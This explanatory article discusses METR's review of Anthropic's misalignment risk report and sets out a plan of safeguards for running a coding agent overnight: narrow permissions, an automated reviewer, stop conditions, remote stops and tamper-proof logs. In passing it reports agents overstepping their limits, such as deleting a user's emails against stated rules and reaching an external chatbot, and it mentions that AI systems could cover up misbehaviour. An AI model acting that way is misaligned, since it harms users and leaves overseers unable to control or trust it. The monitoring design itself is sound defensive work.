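METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

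Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Outsiders cannot judge the withheld examples. The review did not test the automated reviewer in Claude Code, so it does not show that Anthropic's catch rate for that product is wrong.

Customers have reason to test a reviewer on their own work before trusting it overnight, and they should also check that it is switched on everywhere. According to the contents list Mowshowitz gives in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's report covers an instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, a developer should not assume that existing precautions will be enough for a stronger model.

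### A plan for 18:00 to 08:00

Suppose the developer from the overnight example wants an agent to rewrite the code that calculates an online shop's delivery charges. The plan below combines seven safeguards. The evidence for each comes from a different setting, and none of the studies tested all seven together.

| Step | Where it comes from | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Air traffic control and hospital handovers | Analogy, supported by a before-and-after study of doctors |
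| Narrowed permissions | Cockpit naps, during which pilots avoid steps that need a cross-check | Reports of two AI incidents |
| Automated reviewer | The second pilot | Experiment with paid testers |
| Stop conditions | Train brakes and automated cars | Analogy, supported by one AI incident |
| On-call person with a remote stop | The alarm on a ship's bridge | Accident and incident reports |
| Pause when nobody answers | Train brakes | Analogy |
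| Catch-up review before full authority returns | The second briefing after a cockpit nap | An accident report and an experiment with programmers |

**Briefing.** At 17:30, the developer writes down the task, what counts as finished and what the agent must leave alone, then reads the agent's plan. As in the hospital handovers, the agent should restate its instructions. This can reveal a misunderstanding, but the agent may still break a rule it has restated, as the deletion of Summer Yue's emails showed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before seeing an AI system's answer. The developer could note which files should change and what a few sample deliveries should cost, then compare those notes with the result in the morning.

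The agent gets a separate copy of the software and an account that cannot open the live customer database, take payments or send messages. The developer tests these limits before leaving. The limits protect against harm even if the agent ignores the briefing and the reviewer makes a mistake.

**Automated reviewer.** The reviewer checks the actions that the permissions still allow, such as installing software from the internet. Like the reviewer in Claude Code, it should not see the agent's explanations. This step has the most direct experimental evidence of the seven, though that evidence comes from the company that sells the reviewer.

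**Stop conditions.** Software outside the agent pauses it after three blocked actions in a row, 200 paid requests, or any attempt to get around the restrictions. The numbers are judgement calls, and the developer can adjust them after a few nights. The agent should have no way to change them.

An on-call colleague receives an alert when the agent pauses or the reviewer finds something suspicious, and needs to be able to stop the agent quickly. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that reached an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. There may have been a good reason for the delay, but the example agent in this section, at 120 actions an hour, would take 300 more actions in that time.

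At 17:50, the colleague should use their phone to stop the agent as a test. The stop should cut off the agent's access rather than send a message, which an agent may ignore. If an alert wakes the colleague at three in the morning, sleep inertia may affect their judgement. They can stop the agent immediately but should wait at least 20 minutes before approving anything. The 20 minutes are borrowed by analogy from the cockpit rule.

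If the colleague sleeps through the alert, the agent stays paused. On a ship, the alarm would go on to wake other crew members because the ship keeps moving. Pausing the agent loses a few hours of work, and a half-finished change to a separate copy does no harm.

**Catch-up review.** At 08:00, the agent's permissions stay narrow while the developer catches up. The agent may have taken 1,680 actions, and reviewing them all at ten seconds each would take 4 hours and 40 minutes. It makes more sense to read the final changes and any requests the agent held back, compare them with the evening's notes, and check a random sample of the log. The developer should also try an order that the agent's tests did not cover, such as a delivery abroad with a partial refund.

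The log must be stored where the agent cannot alter it. Rein says current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, but argues that developers should protect the systems that record it as carefully as other critical security equipment.

An AI system can help search a long log but may miss part of it. Anthropic first used AI agents to look for incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests. The search overlooked a set of transcripts, and the company found an incident from January only after discovering that set in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan, which turned up no further incidents of similar severity. Before stepping away, a developer can reduce this risk by listing every place the agent keeps records.

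Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval. If the developer has promised the new delivery charges by nine o'clock, a colleague should decide whether the changes go live and whether the agent gets its full permissions back.

A developer who works alone may have nobody else to put on call. The alert could go to the developer's own phone, but they may sleep through it, so the permissions and stop conditions need to be strict enough for a night when nobody answers. The agent can handle the delivery charges overnight, but refunds should wait until the daytime.
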